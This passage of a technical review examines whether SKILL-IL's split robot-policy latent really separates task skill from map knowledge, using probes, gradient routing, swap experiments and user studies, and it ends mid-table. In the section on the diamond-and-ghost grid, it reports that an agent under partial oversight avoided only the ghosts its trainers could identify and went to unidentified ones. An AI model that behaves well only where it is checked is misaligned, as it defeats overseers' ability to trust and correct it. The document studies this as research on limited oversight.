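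Clusters can also reflect the training loss. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Learning for Unified Robotic Manipulation via Predictive Dynamics Adaptation*, trained one encoder on ten tasks and several robot arms, and their t-SNE plot groups the resulting vectors by task rather than by robot. But one of their losses used the task labels to produce this grouping:

−log [exp(sim(cᵢ, cⱼ)/τ) / Σₖ exp(sim(cᵢ, cₖ)/τ)]

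Here cᵢ and cⱼ come from the same task, sim measures how similar two vectors are, and τ is a constant. The loss is small when vectors from the same task are more alike than vectors from different tasks, so the plot mainly confirms that training worked. It doesn't rule out that the vectors also contain information about the robot. Liu and colleagues wanted them to, and added another loss that is smaller when the vector helps predict how the particular robot will move.

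### The task probe in SKILL-IL

Bian and colleagues froze their trained policy, recorded its latents and trained a simple network to pick the right task label out of six from one part alone. On 500 latents it hadn't seen, the network was right 99.2% of the time from the skill part and 12.7% of the time from the knowledge part. They conclude that training has concentrated all the information about each task's skill in the skill part.

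The skill part clearly reveals the task. Whether the knowledge part contains nothing about it is harder to say, and the 12.7% is a little strange because it is lower than guessing should give. With balanced labels and no information, scores would scatter around 16.7% with a standard error of

√(0.167 × 0.833 / 500) ≈ 0.017

so 12.7% is about 2.4 standard errors too low. It could be bad luck, or the mix of tasks could have differed between the training and test latents. If one task was simply more common than the others in both sets, a probe with no information could have beaten 16.7% by always naming that task. The probe may therefore have fitted accidental patterns in its training data, and a probe that does this can miss a faint signal. The gated VAE is a warning here, since its regressors missed a rotation that its latent did contain.

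Still, the gap between 99.2% and 12.7% is far too big for this to explain. In an ordinary latent, where each number mixes many quantities, either half would probably reveal the task fairly well. Something in the training seems to have made the two parts of SKILL-IL's latent hold different information.

The paper doesn't establish the cause, which could be the masks, the paired episodes, the loss weights or some combination, because it reports no probe on a policy trained without gating. It also gives no score for a randomly chosen half of the latent, which would show how much any half reveals. It gives only one figure per part, with no spread over training runs. Locatello and colleagues found that the random seed alone could change disentanglement scores a great deal. Their models had no hints about the factors, so SKILL-IL may well be more stable, but one figure per part isn't enough to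 tell.

### Maps redrawn from one part

The obvious companion test would be to predict the environment from each part. Bian and colleagues say they couldn't do this because the crafting world has no fixed number of layouts to recognise. They trained two image decoders instead, one on the skill part and one on the knowledge part, and stopped each when it reached its best accuracy. They then compared the pictures for latents that the decoders hadn't seen. In the published example, the robot's task was to chop down trees:

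| Input to the decoder | Resulting picture |
|---|---|
| Knowledge part | An almost perfect copy of the map |
| Skill part | Nothing that resembles the map |
| Both parts | The map without a red hammer and a purple house, which the task didn't require |

It is odd that the picture from both parts lacks the hammer and the house that appear in the knowledge-only picture. The full latent includes the knowledge part, so a decoder that receives all of it could ignore the skill part and draw them too. Bian and colleagues suggest that the two parts may encode some of the less prominent details jointly, and they compare this to neuroscience findings that the two kinds of memory never separate completely. But joint encoding would produce the opposite result, with details missing from the knowledge-only picture and present in the full one.

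A more likely explanation is that the decoders were trained differently. The two that worked from a single part were new, and each was trained for a single purpose. If the full picture came from SKILL-IL's own decoder, that decoder had also been trained to draw different maps in skill mode, alongside the policy's other losses. It would then have left out a hammer that the latent did record, and an operator who relied on the picture would wrongly believe that the policy had no record of it.

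On the validation data, the average reconstruction loss was about 300 times lower from the knowledge part than from the skill part. In the second environment, where the robot navigates to a target on a map, it was about 250 times lower. These are good results for the knowledge part, because a loss that low requires a detailed record of the map. They are weaker evidence about the skill part, because the ratio can change when the skill part doesn't. If the losses were 0.3 and 0.001, for example, a better decoder might halve the smaller one and so double the ratio from 300 to 600.

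To find out whether the skill part contains any information about the map, we would need the loss of a decoder that receives no latent and draws the same typical map every time. If that loss were also 0.3, the skill part would have contributed nothing, whereas a loss of 0.5 would mean it contains quite a lot. Bian and colleagues report only the ratios. The training loss ignores empty pixels, so if they also used it for this comparison, a decoder could draw extra rocks on empty ground without penalty.

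### Which task, or how to do it

A probe can score 100% on six tasks if the skill part contains a different code for each one, such as the numbers 1 to 6. These codes would identify the task without containing any information about how to do it. That information would be in the weights of the policy network, which turns the code and the current image into actions.

SKILL-IL's inputs make this reading plausible. The encoder receives an image from the beginning of a trajectory and one from the end, but never the actions in between. If a rock is present in the first image and missing from the last, the latent can encode that someone broke it. But if two demonstrators take different routes to the hammer and approach the rock from different sides, and their first and last images are the same, the encoder produces the same latent for both. The skill part therefore can't encode any aspect of technique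 that doesn't show in those two images.

This isn't necessarily a flaw in the design, because SKILL-IL treats skill as whatever two episodes with the same tasks have in common, which includes the tasks' identity. The skill part may also contain more, such as which tool the task needs, but a probe with six labels wouldn't detect it. Still, Bian and colleagues describe the skill in the latent as the ability to solve the current task, and the probe doesn't support that strong a claim. On this evidence, "task part" would be a more accurate label.

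A probe for actions would be more informative. *UniLAP* (2026), which trains one policy for several kinds of robot, fits a linear regression from the latent to the recorded sequence of actions and reports R², the share of the variation in the actions that the regression explains. It uses about 3,000 short windows from each of three data sets and repeats the fit on five held-out splits. The floor for comparison is the score from a random projection of a frozen vision network's image features, with the same number of dimensions as the latent, which shows how well appearance alone predicts the actions. The ceiling is the score from a teacher model's latent. The policy's latent reached 62.4% of the ceiling on one data set and 56.5% on another, and equalled it on the third. It scored far above the floor on all three.

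The most useful baseline for SKILL-IL would be the task label alone. One regression would predict the next action from the current image and the skill part, and another would predict it from the current image and the label. If both did equally well on new maps, the skill part would contain nothing useful beyond the label.

### Why a mask does not keep information out

The mask in SKILL-IL stops the skill part from learning when two episodes share only a map. The skill part could still encode maps even though it isn't trained to, and an experiment with handwritten digits shows why.

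Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, generalise the kind of masking that SKILL-IL uses. Training normally works backwards through a network to find how each internal value v affects the loss L, by adding up v's effects through every later value u that depends on it. Gradient routing gives each connection a weight α, which the user can set separately for every training example:

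∂̃L/∂̃v = Σᵤ α(v,u) · ∂̃L/∂̃u · ∂u/∂v

The tilde marks the altered derivative. Training is ordinary when every α is 1. If α is 0 on some connection, no gradient from that example passes through it. The forward computation is the same in both cases. SKILL-IL's mask corresponds to setting α to 0 at the entrance to one part of the latent.

The experiment used MNIST, a dataset of small handwritten digits with 60,000 training images. An encoder compressed each image into 32 numbers, and a decoder rebuilt the image from them. Cloud and colleagues wanted the top 16 numbers to encode the digits 0 to 4 and the bottom 16 to encode 5 to 9. For a training image of a 3, for instance, the correction from the reconstruction error could pass only through the top 16 numbers.

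To check the result, they also trained two part decoders, which they call certificates, each to rebuild all ten digits from one half of the encoding. Training these didn't affect the encoder. If the main decoder can rebuild a 3 but the certificate for the bottom half can't, the information about the 3 must be in the top half.

The loss also included two penalties. An L1 penalty added 0.003 times the sum of the absolute values of the 32 numbers, and a second penalty discouraged correlations between the halves. The table gives the average error per pixel for the certificate that saw only the bottom half, over 20 runs:

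| Training | Error on 0–4 | Error on 5–9 |
|---|---|---|
| Masks and both penalties | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Masks and the L1 penalty only | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Masks, no penalties, one main decoder | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Masks, no penalties, a separate main decoder for each group | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| No masks, both penalties, all digits | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| No masks, no penalties, 5–9 only | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| No masks, a weaker L1 penalty, 5–9 only | 0.27 | 0.11 |

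With masks and both penalties, the method worked very well. The certificate rebuilt the digits 5 to 9 and drew almost the same picture for every digit from 0 to 4, as a decoder does when it has no information about its input.

The penalties were essential. Without them, an encoder trained only on the digits 5 to 9 encoded 0 to 4 just as well. A 3 has curves much like those of a 5 or an 8, and an encoder that can describe strokes in general can describe those of a new digit. Masks without penalties were no better. In one version, the certificate could rebuild every digit from the bottom half, and in the other it could rebuild none of them.

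The L1 penalty works because the masks don't apply to it. If the image is a 3, a value of 2 in one of the bottom numbers adds 0.006 to the loss. The mask blocks any signal that this number is useful for rebuilding the 3, so training can only shrink it towards zero. With the L1 penalty and training on only the digits 5 to 9, the split appeared even without masks. The penalty removes the information from one half of the numbers, and the mask determines which half that is.

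In a gated VAE, the KL term can replace the L1 penalty. SKILL-IL's published loss has no KL term, so the skill part could still contain traces of the old map, even though they don't help to draw the new one.

The decoder's failure to draw a map from the skill part suggests that most of the map information disappeared from that part. A KL term in the actual code could explain this, as could the loss that pulls the robot's latent towards the latent of its reference demonstration. The digit experiment therefore isn't evidence that SKILL-IL failed. Evidence that it succeeded has to come from measurements of the finished latent, because the mask alone gives no reason to believe it did.

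Cloud and colleagues call the separation of digits "unnatural" and say it took a particular set-up and heavy regularisation. With other settings, the errors usually still differed between the two groups of digits, but the pictures looked less clear-cut. Results varied little between runs, though, and the method could also divide the encoding into ten parts, one per digit. Skill and knowledge might be easier to separate than digits, because a task and a map have less in common than a 3 and an 8. But an encoder that infers the task from a missing rock must be able to recognise rocks, and it needs the same ability to encode the map.

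### When the scene gives the task away

Even a perfect training method may not be able to keep information about the task out of a record of the environment. In *ReSteer*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) studied why VLAs tend to continue their original task when a user gives a new instruction halfway through. They suspected that the policies could infer the task from the camera images and so had little need for the instruction.

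To test this, they collected latents from a policy's visual encoder at different moments during ten LIBERO tasks, using two cameras. The encoder received no information from the instruction. A linear probe trained on about 500 examples identified the task in 95.8% of about 100 held-out examples, compared with 10% for random guessing. Each task seems to have had its own scene, so the objects on the table could have been enough to identify it.

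A second experiment removed that clue by using a single scene and two recorded trajectories that began the same way but followed different instructions. The probe couldn't reliably distinguish them before the robot grasped anything, but its accuracy rose quickly to nearly 100% after contact.

A designer can remove the clue in the first experiment by training on every combination of task and scene, which SKILL-IL's simulator can largely produce. No choice of training data removes the clue in the second experiment, because once the robot is holding a hammer over a broken rock, any accurate record of its surroundings shows what it has been doing.

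This makes SKILL-IL's results for the knowledge part harder to reconcile. The encoder sees both the first and last images of a trajectory. If a decoder could redraw both almost perfectly from the knowledge part, anyone could name the task by comparing them and noticing the missing rock. A probe that did the same would score far above 12.7%, because the decoded images can't contain more information about the episode than the knowledge part does.

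Perhaps the knowledge part encodes only the map at the start of the episode. That would fit its training, since two episodes that share a map begin with the same map and end with different ones. Or the decoder may miss the few squares that changed, which would hardly affect its average loss. The information may also have been there without the probe finding it. The first explanation would be the best for the theory, but an operator would then see an outdated map after the first change, such as a tree being felled.

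The starting map may also reveal something about the task, as Bian accepts in the thesis. Von Kügelgen and colleagues found that a part can predict a factor it doesn't contain if that factor depends on one it does contain. The score of a probe that receives the true starting map is therefore a fairer target for the knowledge part than a score at chance level. If the map allowed 30% accuracy and the knowledge part allowed 60%, the extra 30 points would come from something other than the map.

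### Controls that would settle the question

Two conditions express what the labels promise, even when tasks and environments are related. Let T be the task and E the environment, which here means the map at the start of the episode. Then

I(uˢ; E | T) = 0  and  I(uᵏ; T | E) = 0

where I is mutual information and the bar means that the quantity after it is already known. According to the first condition, someone who knows the task learns nothing more about the map from the skill part. According to the second, someone who knows the map learns nothing more about the task from the knowledge part. Both conditions would also hold if the parts were empty, so the parts must still pass the tests that SKILL-IL already passes, with the task readable from one and the map from the other.

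Testing the condition on the skill part requires an environment probe, which SKILL-IL doesn't include. The lack of a fixed set of layouts is easy to work around, because a simulator can save twenty maps and reuse them. The robot would break a rock many times on each map, starting from different positions, and a probe would be trained to predict the map from the skill part. Accuracy near 5%, which is chance level, would mean that the probe had found no information about the map. Keeping the task the same would prevent the probe from using it as a clue. Alternatively, a probe could classify whether two skill latents came from the same map, which doesn't require a fixed set of maps.

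*Learning Additively Compositional Latent Actions for Embodied AI* (2026) runs a similar test on other robot latents. It takes 3,200 latents from each of four robot data sets, trains a small network on 80% of them to identify which data set each came from, and uses the network's accuracy on the rest to measure leakage. Guessing would give 25% accuracy. But the data sets presumably differ in their tasks as well as their surroundings, so a high score could have several causes. Keeping the task the same across data sets would avoid this problem.

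For the knowledge part, the researcher would fix the map, vary the task, and train a probe to identify the task. Both probes should be tested in linear and non-linear versions, and the test latents should come from different episodes than the training latents. Two moments from one episode look much alike, so a probe trained on one may classify the other correctly without having learned anything general.

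A low leakage score is convincing only if the same test can detect a known leak. *CLAW* (2026) includes this check in its evaluation of latents that represent actions. It takes a latent inferred in one context, applies it in other contexts where the true action was the same, and measures whether the effect carries over. Leakage ranges from 0, for an oracle that predicts the correct next image in every context, to 1, for a deliberately bad latent that only copies the future image. *CLAW* also warns that leakage can fall towards zero merely because the model makes little use of the latent. In SKILL-IL, a researcher could copy a few numbers from the knowledge part into the skill part, scale them down, and check how small they can get before the environment probe fails to detect them.

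Finally, the researcher should run the same probes on two comparison policies, each trained with several random seeds. One would train on the usual pairs of episodes but without masks, and the other without pairs or masks. Because these latents have no meaningful halves, the researcher would divide them at random many times and record how far apart the two halves score. If the policy with pairs but no masks separated the task from the map as well as SKILL-IL, the pairs would explain the separation. If random halves sometimes differed by as much as 99.2% and 12.7%, the original result would be much less impressive, though that seems unlikely.

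## Does the robot act on the parts as labelled?

The task probe shows that SKILL-IL's skill part contains information about the task, but not that the policy network uses this information to choose actions. A network can carry information that its later layers don't use, and a probe can't detect this because the probe's score doesn't depend on what the robot does.

### Information that nothing uses

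*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) describes a network that takes three numbers, i, j and k, and computes three intermediate values: i + j, i + j + k, and k. Its output is a copy of the second value. For the inputs 2, 3 and 4, the intermediate values are 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. A probe can recover i + j perfectly from the first value and k perfectly from the third, but overwriting the first value with 50 leaves the output at 9. The output depends on i + j only through the second value. SKILL-IL's policy could likewise leave unused some information that a probe can recover from the latent, since the policy also receives the current image.

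Trained networks show the same mismatch in both directions. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) tested vision transformers, which process an image as patches, on a counting task. In the last layer, probes could read the count from the activations of the patches that showed the objects, but replacing those activations no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, replacing them changed the answer even though probes recovered little about the count. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to compare the features a probe uses with those that affect the model's output. Removing features used only by the probe changed its prediction but not the model's behaviour.

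Robot policies also carry information they barely use. Grant and colleagues gave VLAs several kinds of instruction, including correct, empty and negated ones. A linear probe on the late layers identified the kind of instruction with over 99% accuracy in every model that takes instructions. Yet when they told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 trials. Whether a policy needs the instruction also depends on the scene. Without an instruction, OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded 96% of the time on tasks where the scene made the goal obvious, but only 12% where several goals were possible. A test of whether a policy uses some piece of information should therefore include situations where the policy can't get it elsewhere.

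For these reasons, the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) doesn't count probing alone as mechanistic interpretability. To find out whether a policy uses a part, researchers have to change the part and observe what the robot does.

### Skill from one episode, knowledge from another

Bian and colleagues report no such intervention, although dividing the latent suggests an obvious one. Suppose a demonstrator breaks a rock on map 1 and makes bread on map 2. The experimenter encodes both episodes and builds a new reference latent from the skill part of the first and the knowledge part of the second. The robot then starts on map 2, which must contain the tools and materials for both tasks. If the labels are right, it should break the rock on map 2. Other outcomes would point to different faults:

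| What the robot does | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Breaks the rock on map 2 | The skill part determines the task |
| Makes bread on map 2 | The policy takes the task from the knowledge part, although the probe found almost no trace of it there |
| Walks to where the hammer was on map 1 | The skill part specifies positions as well as the task |
| Wanders or stops | The policy can't combine parts from different episodes, or the new latent is unlike any it met in training |

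The third outcome is a real possibility, since π0.5 went to the old coordinates when Grant and colleagues injected activations from another task.

The experimenter should swap the parts before the robot has touched anything. Chen and colleagues found in *ReSteer* that, after contact, the visual latents reveal the task. A robot that already holds a hammer might therefore break the rock whatever the skill part contains.

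Even if the robot breaks the rock on map 2, as hoped, half the question would remain unanswered. The robot must have found the hammer there, but it could have located it from the current image without using the knowledge part. SKILL-IL's subtraction makes this problem worse.

### What the subtraction removes

If the reference latent is [s*, k*] and the latent for the robot's own progress is [s, k], with s for skill and k for knowledge, the policy's input is

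[s* − s, k* − k]

together with the current image. Anything the two latents have in common cancels. What follows is an inference from the published equations, and Bian and colleagues don't discuss it.

The effect depends on whether the demonstration and the robot's own run share a map, which the paper doesn't state directly. In the original plan-vector system, they usually didn't, because Devin and colleagues randomized the number and positions of objects at each reset and paired runs by task alone. SKILL-IL uses the same kind of input in the same crafting world. But Bian's thesis describes knowledge mode as one where the robot has to break a rock after seeing a demonstration of bread-making on the same map. In the navigation experiments, the goal is a point on a map, which a demonstration on another map could hardly specify. The two runs most likely share a map in knowledge mode and in navigation,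 but not in skill mode.

When the map is shared, the code for its fixed features cancels out, as in the earlier case of k − k = 0. For example, if one number in the knowledge part gives the hammer's column, the policy receives 0 in place of that number, wherever the hammer is.

The difference can still include changes to the map. If the rock is gone from the last image of the demonstration but still in the robot's current image, the difference can show where the rock is. This would be useful to the robot, but the difference describes what remains of the task and leaves out walls and unused objects.

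When the maps differ, the knowledge parts don't cancel, but the difference mixes them. If the hammer is in column 7 in the demonstration and column 3 on the robot's map, the policy receives 4, the same as for columns 9 and 5. If the current image shows the robot's hammer in column 3, the policy could infer that the demonstrator's was in column 7, but it has no use for that fact.

With a different code, the subtraction doesn't necessarily hide the robot's map when the demonstration comes from another map. Suppose the knowledge part has one number per column, 1 where the hammer is and 0 elsewhere. The difference then has a 1 at column 7 and a −1 at column 3, and the policy could learn that the −1 marks its own hammer.

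The experiments suggest that some information about the surroundings survives the subtraction. When Bian and colleagues removed the separate route for the current image, success in the crafting world fell from 84% to 65%, and the average episode grew from about 20 steps to 27. The encoder still received the current image as the second half of the pair that represents progress, so everything the robot saw had to pass through the subtraction. A policy that received no positions would be unlikely to succeed 65% of the time on random layouts. The positions could have come through the skill part, though, since the experiment removed neither part.

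The navigation results are also some evidence that the policy uses the knowledge part. When the two parts were the same size, the robot reached its target 90% of the time. Enlarging the knowledge part raised this to 98%, and enlarging the skill part lowered it to 84%. However, Bian and colleagues give only one figure for each version, and resizing the parts could also affect how well the encoder trains.

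### Making the two sources disagree

Because of the subtraction, the simple swap may not test the knowledge part. In that test, the knowledge part of the reference comes from map 2, where the robot is working. If that part encodes only the fixed map, the subtraction cancels it, and the policy receives zeros in that half of its input. The robot's success would then be good evidence only for the skill part.

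A better test would make the knowledge part disagree with the image. The experimenter could build two maps that differ only in whether the hammer is in the left or right corner. The robot would first do the task with the hammer on the left, using a demonstration from the same map, while the program records the knowledge half of the difference at each step. The robot would then repeat the task with the hammer on the right, while the program overwrites the knowledge half with the recorded values.

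If the robot walks to the empty left corner, the policy relies on the knowledge part for the hammer's position. If it walks to the hammer it can see, either the policy ignores the knowledge part or the image outweighs it. Repeating the test on the version without the separate image route would help distinguish these two explanations, because that policy needs the knowledge part more. The experimenter should also overwrite only the skill part, which should change the task but not the places the robot uses.

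Several controls would make the result more convincing. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) edits the hidden states of networks that predict how a scene will unfold. It compares each edit with no edit, a random edit and an edit towards the wrong target. It also requires the edit to produce the whole intended trajectory, since an edit might change an immediate reading and nothing afterwards. For SKILL-IL, values recorded with the hammer in a third corner should send the robot to that corner, and random values of the same size should not send it anywhere in particular.

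Without such controls, a change in behaviour is hard to interpret. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) warns that a powerful edit can also damage information it wasn't meant to change. If the robot stops after an edit to the knowledge part, the edit may have removed the map, or it may have disrupted the rest of the policy.

Grant and colleagues' injections show that experiments of this kind are practical. On the real arm, control injections of random vectors of the same size produced the old task in only 1 of 48 trials. They also injected activations separately into the two components of SmolVLA. When they overwrote the component that generates movements, the old behaviour prevailed 78.6% of the time and the robot reached for the wrong places. When they overwrote the vision-language component, the old behaviour prevailed only 25.6% of the time and the robot tended to stall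 until time ran out. The two components therefore affect behaviour differently. SKILL-IL lacks this kind of evidence for its two parts.

### Two modules, one switched off

Masked training can produce parts with separate effects on behaviour, at least in a very simple world. Cloud and colleagues, whose handwritten-digit experiment showed that masks alone don't keep information out of a part, also used gradient routing to train a policy that moves around a 5 × 5 grid. Each grid has a diamond and a ghost at random positions, and an episode ends when the agent reaches either one or after 32 steps. They wanted the agent to go to the diamond and not the ghost, but the training program had information about which one the agent had reached only some of the time.

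The policy contains a diamond module and a ghost module, each of which sees the whole grid. A third network, the gate, outputs a number Γ between 0 and 1 that sets how much each module contributes:

output = Γ · (diamond module) + (1 − Γ) · (ghost module)

A final layer turns this output into probabilities for the four directions. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching either square. If the episode is labelled as reaching the diamond, the mask lets only the diamond module learn from it, and an extra loss trains the gate to favour that module. If it is labelled as reaching the ghost, the same happens with the ghost module. If the episode is unlabelled, the whole policy learns from it in the ordinary way. After training, the researchers set Γ to 1, which switches off the ghost module.

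The oversight level is the probability that the program can identify a given square. The agent can see which squares the program can identify, so it can learn to behave well only when this affects its reward. An ordinary policy that was penalised for reaching ghosts the program could identify avoided those ghosts and went to nearby ones the program couldn't identify. A second comparison method discarded every episode with an unidentified outcome.

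With 1% oversight, the policy with its ghost module switched off did better than both alternatives, and with 5% it did about as well as they did with 30%. With 10% oversight, the method that discarded episodes failed to learn the task however long it trained. Cloud and colleagues also trained an "oracle" on the same share of episodes, but they chose the episodes at random and revealed every outcome, which the rules of the problem don't allow. The oracle needed three to four times as many training steps to match gradient routing, although its final score was about 0.2 higher, on a scale where reaching the diamond is worth at most 1.

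The shortfall arose because switching off the ghost module didn't teach the agent to avoid ghosts. The agent almost never set out for a ghost, but it would walk onto one that lay on the shortest path to the diamond. The modules needed both the masks and a trainable gate to specialise reliably. With masks but a gate fixed at 0.5, they began to specialise early in training, but on average the effect faded. With a trainable gate and no masks, they didn't specialise reliably.

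This is stronger evidence than a probe score, because the researchers changed a part and the agent's behaviour changed roughly as expected from that part's label. But the modules divide the policy by goal, and each must contain its own way of moving and of reading the grid, so the experiment doesn't show that skill and knowledge can be separated. SKILL-IL also has nothing like the gate, which directly controls how much each module contributes when the agent acts.

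Cloud and colleagues describe the setting as simplistic and narrow. They point out that the method works only if the remaining module behaves sensibly on its own, which isn't generally true. A module may have controlled behaviour in only some situations during training, and switching off the other module leaves it in control of the rest. They also expect dispositions, such as choosing the diamond, to be easier to isolate than capabilities, such as finding the shortest path, because different behaviours often need the same capabilities. If they are right, the separation SKILL-IL attempts is the harder kind, because both skill and knowledge of the map are closer to capabilities.

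### Swapping subskills in a model of people

Swapping parts of a latent can also be a training method. *Disentangled Skill Representations for Predictive Human Modeling* (Schrum, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) presents SAIL, a system that predicts how a particular person will drive a racing car or swing a baseball bat. SAIL doesn't control a robot, and "skill" here means how good a person is at something.

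SAIL learns one latent vector for each person from all of that person's recorded attempts. The vector has a separate slice for each subskill. Racing has six: vehicle handling, gaze control, know-how, control inputs, physical ability and perceptual ability. Baseball has three, which concern how the batter transfers momentum through the body and briefly steadies the pelvis and the thigh. The track, or the type of batting practice, is a separate input. To predict a person's movements, SAIL blends typical expert and novice trajectories:

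predicted trajectory = α · expert + (1 − α) · novice

The vector determines α separately for each moment and each measured quantity. If an expert takes a corner at 100 km/h, a novice takes it at 70, and α is 0.5 for speed at that moment, the prediction is 85.

Drills and tests measure each subskill. For example, peak sideways force in a cornering drill measures vehicle handling, and a written test measures know-how. Suppose driver A reaches 0.8 g in the drill and driver B reaches 1.1 g. In a swap, the program puts B's vehicle-handling slice into A's vector and keeps A's other five slices. SAIL generates a trajectory from the hybrid vector, and a second network has to predict 1.1 g from that trajectory. The swap is repeated for every subskill, so training pushes each measurement to depend on its own slice, whichever person the other slices come from.

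Schrum and colleagues score the result in three ways. The alignment ratio compares how well a slice predicts its own measurements with how well it predicts the others. The targeted change index is higher when a swap changes mainly the features of the trajectory that it should change. The relative influence ratio compares how much a feature changes when the researchers disturb its own slice with how much it changes when they disturb another. Alignment is thus a test of what a slice contains, and the other two scores are tests of what it does. The table also includes SAIL without swaps and AE-LC, an autoencoder that uses the measurements to constrain its latent directly:

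| Score | SAIL | SAIL without swaps | AE-LC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing: alignment ratio | 3.25 | 1.24 | 2.40 |
| Racing: targeted change index | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Racing: relative influence ratio | 2.11 | 1.76 | 1.56 |
| Baseball: alignment ratio | 0.758 | 0.416 | 0.724 |
| Baseball: targeted change index | 0.146 | 0.139 | 0.144 |
| Baseball: relative influence ratio | 1.244 | 1.129 | 1.122 |

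SAIL has the highest score in every row. According to Schrum and colleagues, removing the swaps substantially reduces all three scores, but only the fall in alignment is clear. In racing, the targeted change index falls by 0.04, with standard errors of 0.06 and 0.10, and the relative influence ratio falls by 0.35, with standard errors of 0.46 and 0.19. The swaps clearly improved what the slices contain, but there is only weak evidence that they improved how the slices affect the robot's actions.

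The baseball results are even weaker. If the alignment ratio is a plain ratio, a score of 0.758 means that the slices predicted other subskills' measurements better than their own. The researchers treat baseball as a secondary test. They had data from 13 players and 74 recorded swings, which they supplemented with synthetic players.

A professional coach rated 22 drivers who weren't in the training data, and the ratings agreed strongly with SAIL's estimates (rank correlation 0.81). But both the ratings and the estimates were of overall skill, so the agreement doesn't validate the separate slices. Schrum and colleagues also acknowledge that the measurements are noisy and may be incomplete.

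Nobody can observe a real driver with A's gaze and B's vehicle handling, so SAIL's swaps have no correct trajectory to compare with the prediction. SKILL-IL has correct actions for its swaps, because its demonstrations come from a search program that can find the right way to break a rock on any map with a rock and a hammer. Bian and colleagues could therefore train on swapped parts with those actions as the target, then test the policy on combinations of task and map that were not in the training data.

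## Do people understand a partitioned policy better?

Probes and swaps can show what a latent contains and whether the robot uses it, but they don't test whether people understand the robot. Bian and colleagues claim that their latent is more human-interpretable and support this with a task probe, redrawn maps and success rates, but they report no study with people. Nobody else seems to have published a user study of a robot policy with a partitioned latent. The best evidence comes from simpler models and from robots whose latents have no reserved parts.

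### Rebuilding a picture with sliders

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* (Ross, Chen and colleagues, 2021) is the closest direct test. It gave people a slider for every dimension of a latent and showed them a target picture and the picture the decoder produced from the current slider settings. They moved the sliders until the two matched, and could skip a target after 30 seconds of unsuccessful effort. Someone who knows which slider controls size and which controls rotation should finish faster than someone who has to experiment.

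One set of targets came from dSprites, the white shapes that Vowels and colleagues used to test the gated VAE. The distance between two pictures x and x′ is

d(x, x′) = Σ|xᵢ − x′ᵢ| / Σ(|xᵢ| + |x′ᵢ|)

where the sums run over the pixels, and a match requires d ≤ 0.1. If both shapes cover 100 pixels and overlap in 90 of them, each has 10 pixels outside the other, so d = 20/200 = 0.1 and the user just succeeds. The other targets, called Sinelines, were curves that add a straight line to a wave:

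xₜ = z₁t + z₂ + z₃ sin(z₄t + z₅)

Participants worked with three five-dimensional latents. A plain autoencoder and a VAE learned two of them from the data. The researchers built the third by making each dimension one of the true factors, such as size or slope. For dSprites they gave a decoder the true factors during training, and for Sinelines they used the formula itself. The results for the third latent therefore show how well people do with a perfectly disentangled latent, which may be better than they could do with any learned one.

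Other participants took a quiz based on the usual ways of displaying a latent. They saw one picture and used example pictures to guess whether a hidden dimension was low, medium or high. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. Each combination of data set and task had 15 participants, recruited online, who worked with all three latents. The quiz scores below come from the version that sorted the examples into low, medium and high groups. The disentanglement score is the kind Vowels and colleagues used.

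| Data and latent | Disentanglement score | Targets rebuilt with sliders | Correct quiz answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, autoencoder | 0.14 | 15% | 61% |
| dSprites, VAE | 0.40 | 51% | 76% |
| dSprites, true factors | 1.00 | 75% | 75% |
| Sinelines, autoencoder | 0.21 | 34% | 81% |
| Sinelines, VAE | 0.40 | 63% | 67% |
| Sinelines, true factors | 1.00 | 83% | 65% |

People using sliders did far better with the true factors than with the autoencoder's latent on both data sets, and both differences remained significant after a strict correction for the study's 435 statistical tests. The VAE fell in between each time, but its differences from the other two latents were not significant after the correction.

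The VAE is also the most relevant of the three to SKILL-IL, because it partly separated the factors into groups. On dSprites, three dimensions mostly encoded position and size, and the other two mostly encoded shape and rotation. One participant, thinking aloud, was confused that two sliders both moved the shape diagonally, and had to experiment within each group. On Sinelines, the VAE separated the line from the wave and gave the line's slope and height a slider each. Another participant identified those two sliders quickly but struggled with the wave. The online study's difficulty ratings were consistent with these comments. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the dSprites VAE 6.2, close to the autoencoder's 6.9, and the Sinelines VAE 4.1, about the same as the true factors at 4.0.

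Each of these comments comes from a single participant, so they are only weak evidence. But they are consistent with block disentanglement, since people could tell which group of sliders to adjust and then had to guess which ones within it.

### Why guessing from examples failed

Quiz scores didn't differ reliably between the latents. On Sinelines, people scored highest with the autoencoder, the most entangled of the three. A second version of the quiz showed latent traversals as rows of pictures. On dSprites, participants who saw traversals answered 56% of questions correctly for the autoencoder, 73% for the VAE and 60% for the true factors. No difference between latents passed the strict threshold in either version.

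Ross and colleagues found two reasons when they listened to people take the quiz. First, participants could answer without working out what a dimension meant. They chose the label of the example that most resembled the quiz picture. The autoencoder sometimes made this very easy, because its "high" examples all looked alike and so did its "low" ones.

The true factors also produced some unfair questions. A shape rotated by almost nothing looks the same as one rotated by almost a full turn, yet the first counts as low and the second as high. If a wave is nearly flat, changing its frequency barely alters the curve. Rotation and frequency can be hard to judge from static images, even though everyone understands what they are. The layout also affected people's answers. Traversals ran from left to right, and participants struggled with horizontal position, where the shape moved in the same direction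 as the row, but answered almost perfectly on vertical position.

People can do well on a quiz about traversal pictures even when the latent is badly entangled, so a smooth, plausible row of pictures isn't evidence that people understand the latent. This weakens evidence that consists only of traversals, such as the faces from Vowels and colleagues or the robot movements from Anakewat and colleagues. The maps that Bian and colleagues decoded from each part are also pictures, and nobody has tested what viewers learn from them.

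Unlike the quiz, the sliders let people change all the dimensions together, put the display and the task in the same place, and gave constant feedback, so the experiment can't show which of these made the difference. It does suggest that researchers who claim a latent is interpretable should let readers operate it. This needn't be difficult, because the study's networks ran in participants' web browsers, and only two people out of hundreds reported problems.

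### A latent with a part for the digit

The next experiment used MNIST, the handwritten digits that Cloud and colleagues also used, and compared five ways of learning a latent. With five continuous dimensions, these were the average shares of targets that people rebuilt:

| Latent | Targets rebuilt |
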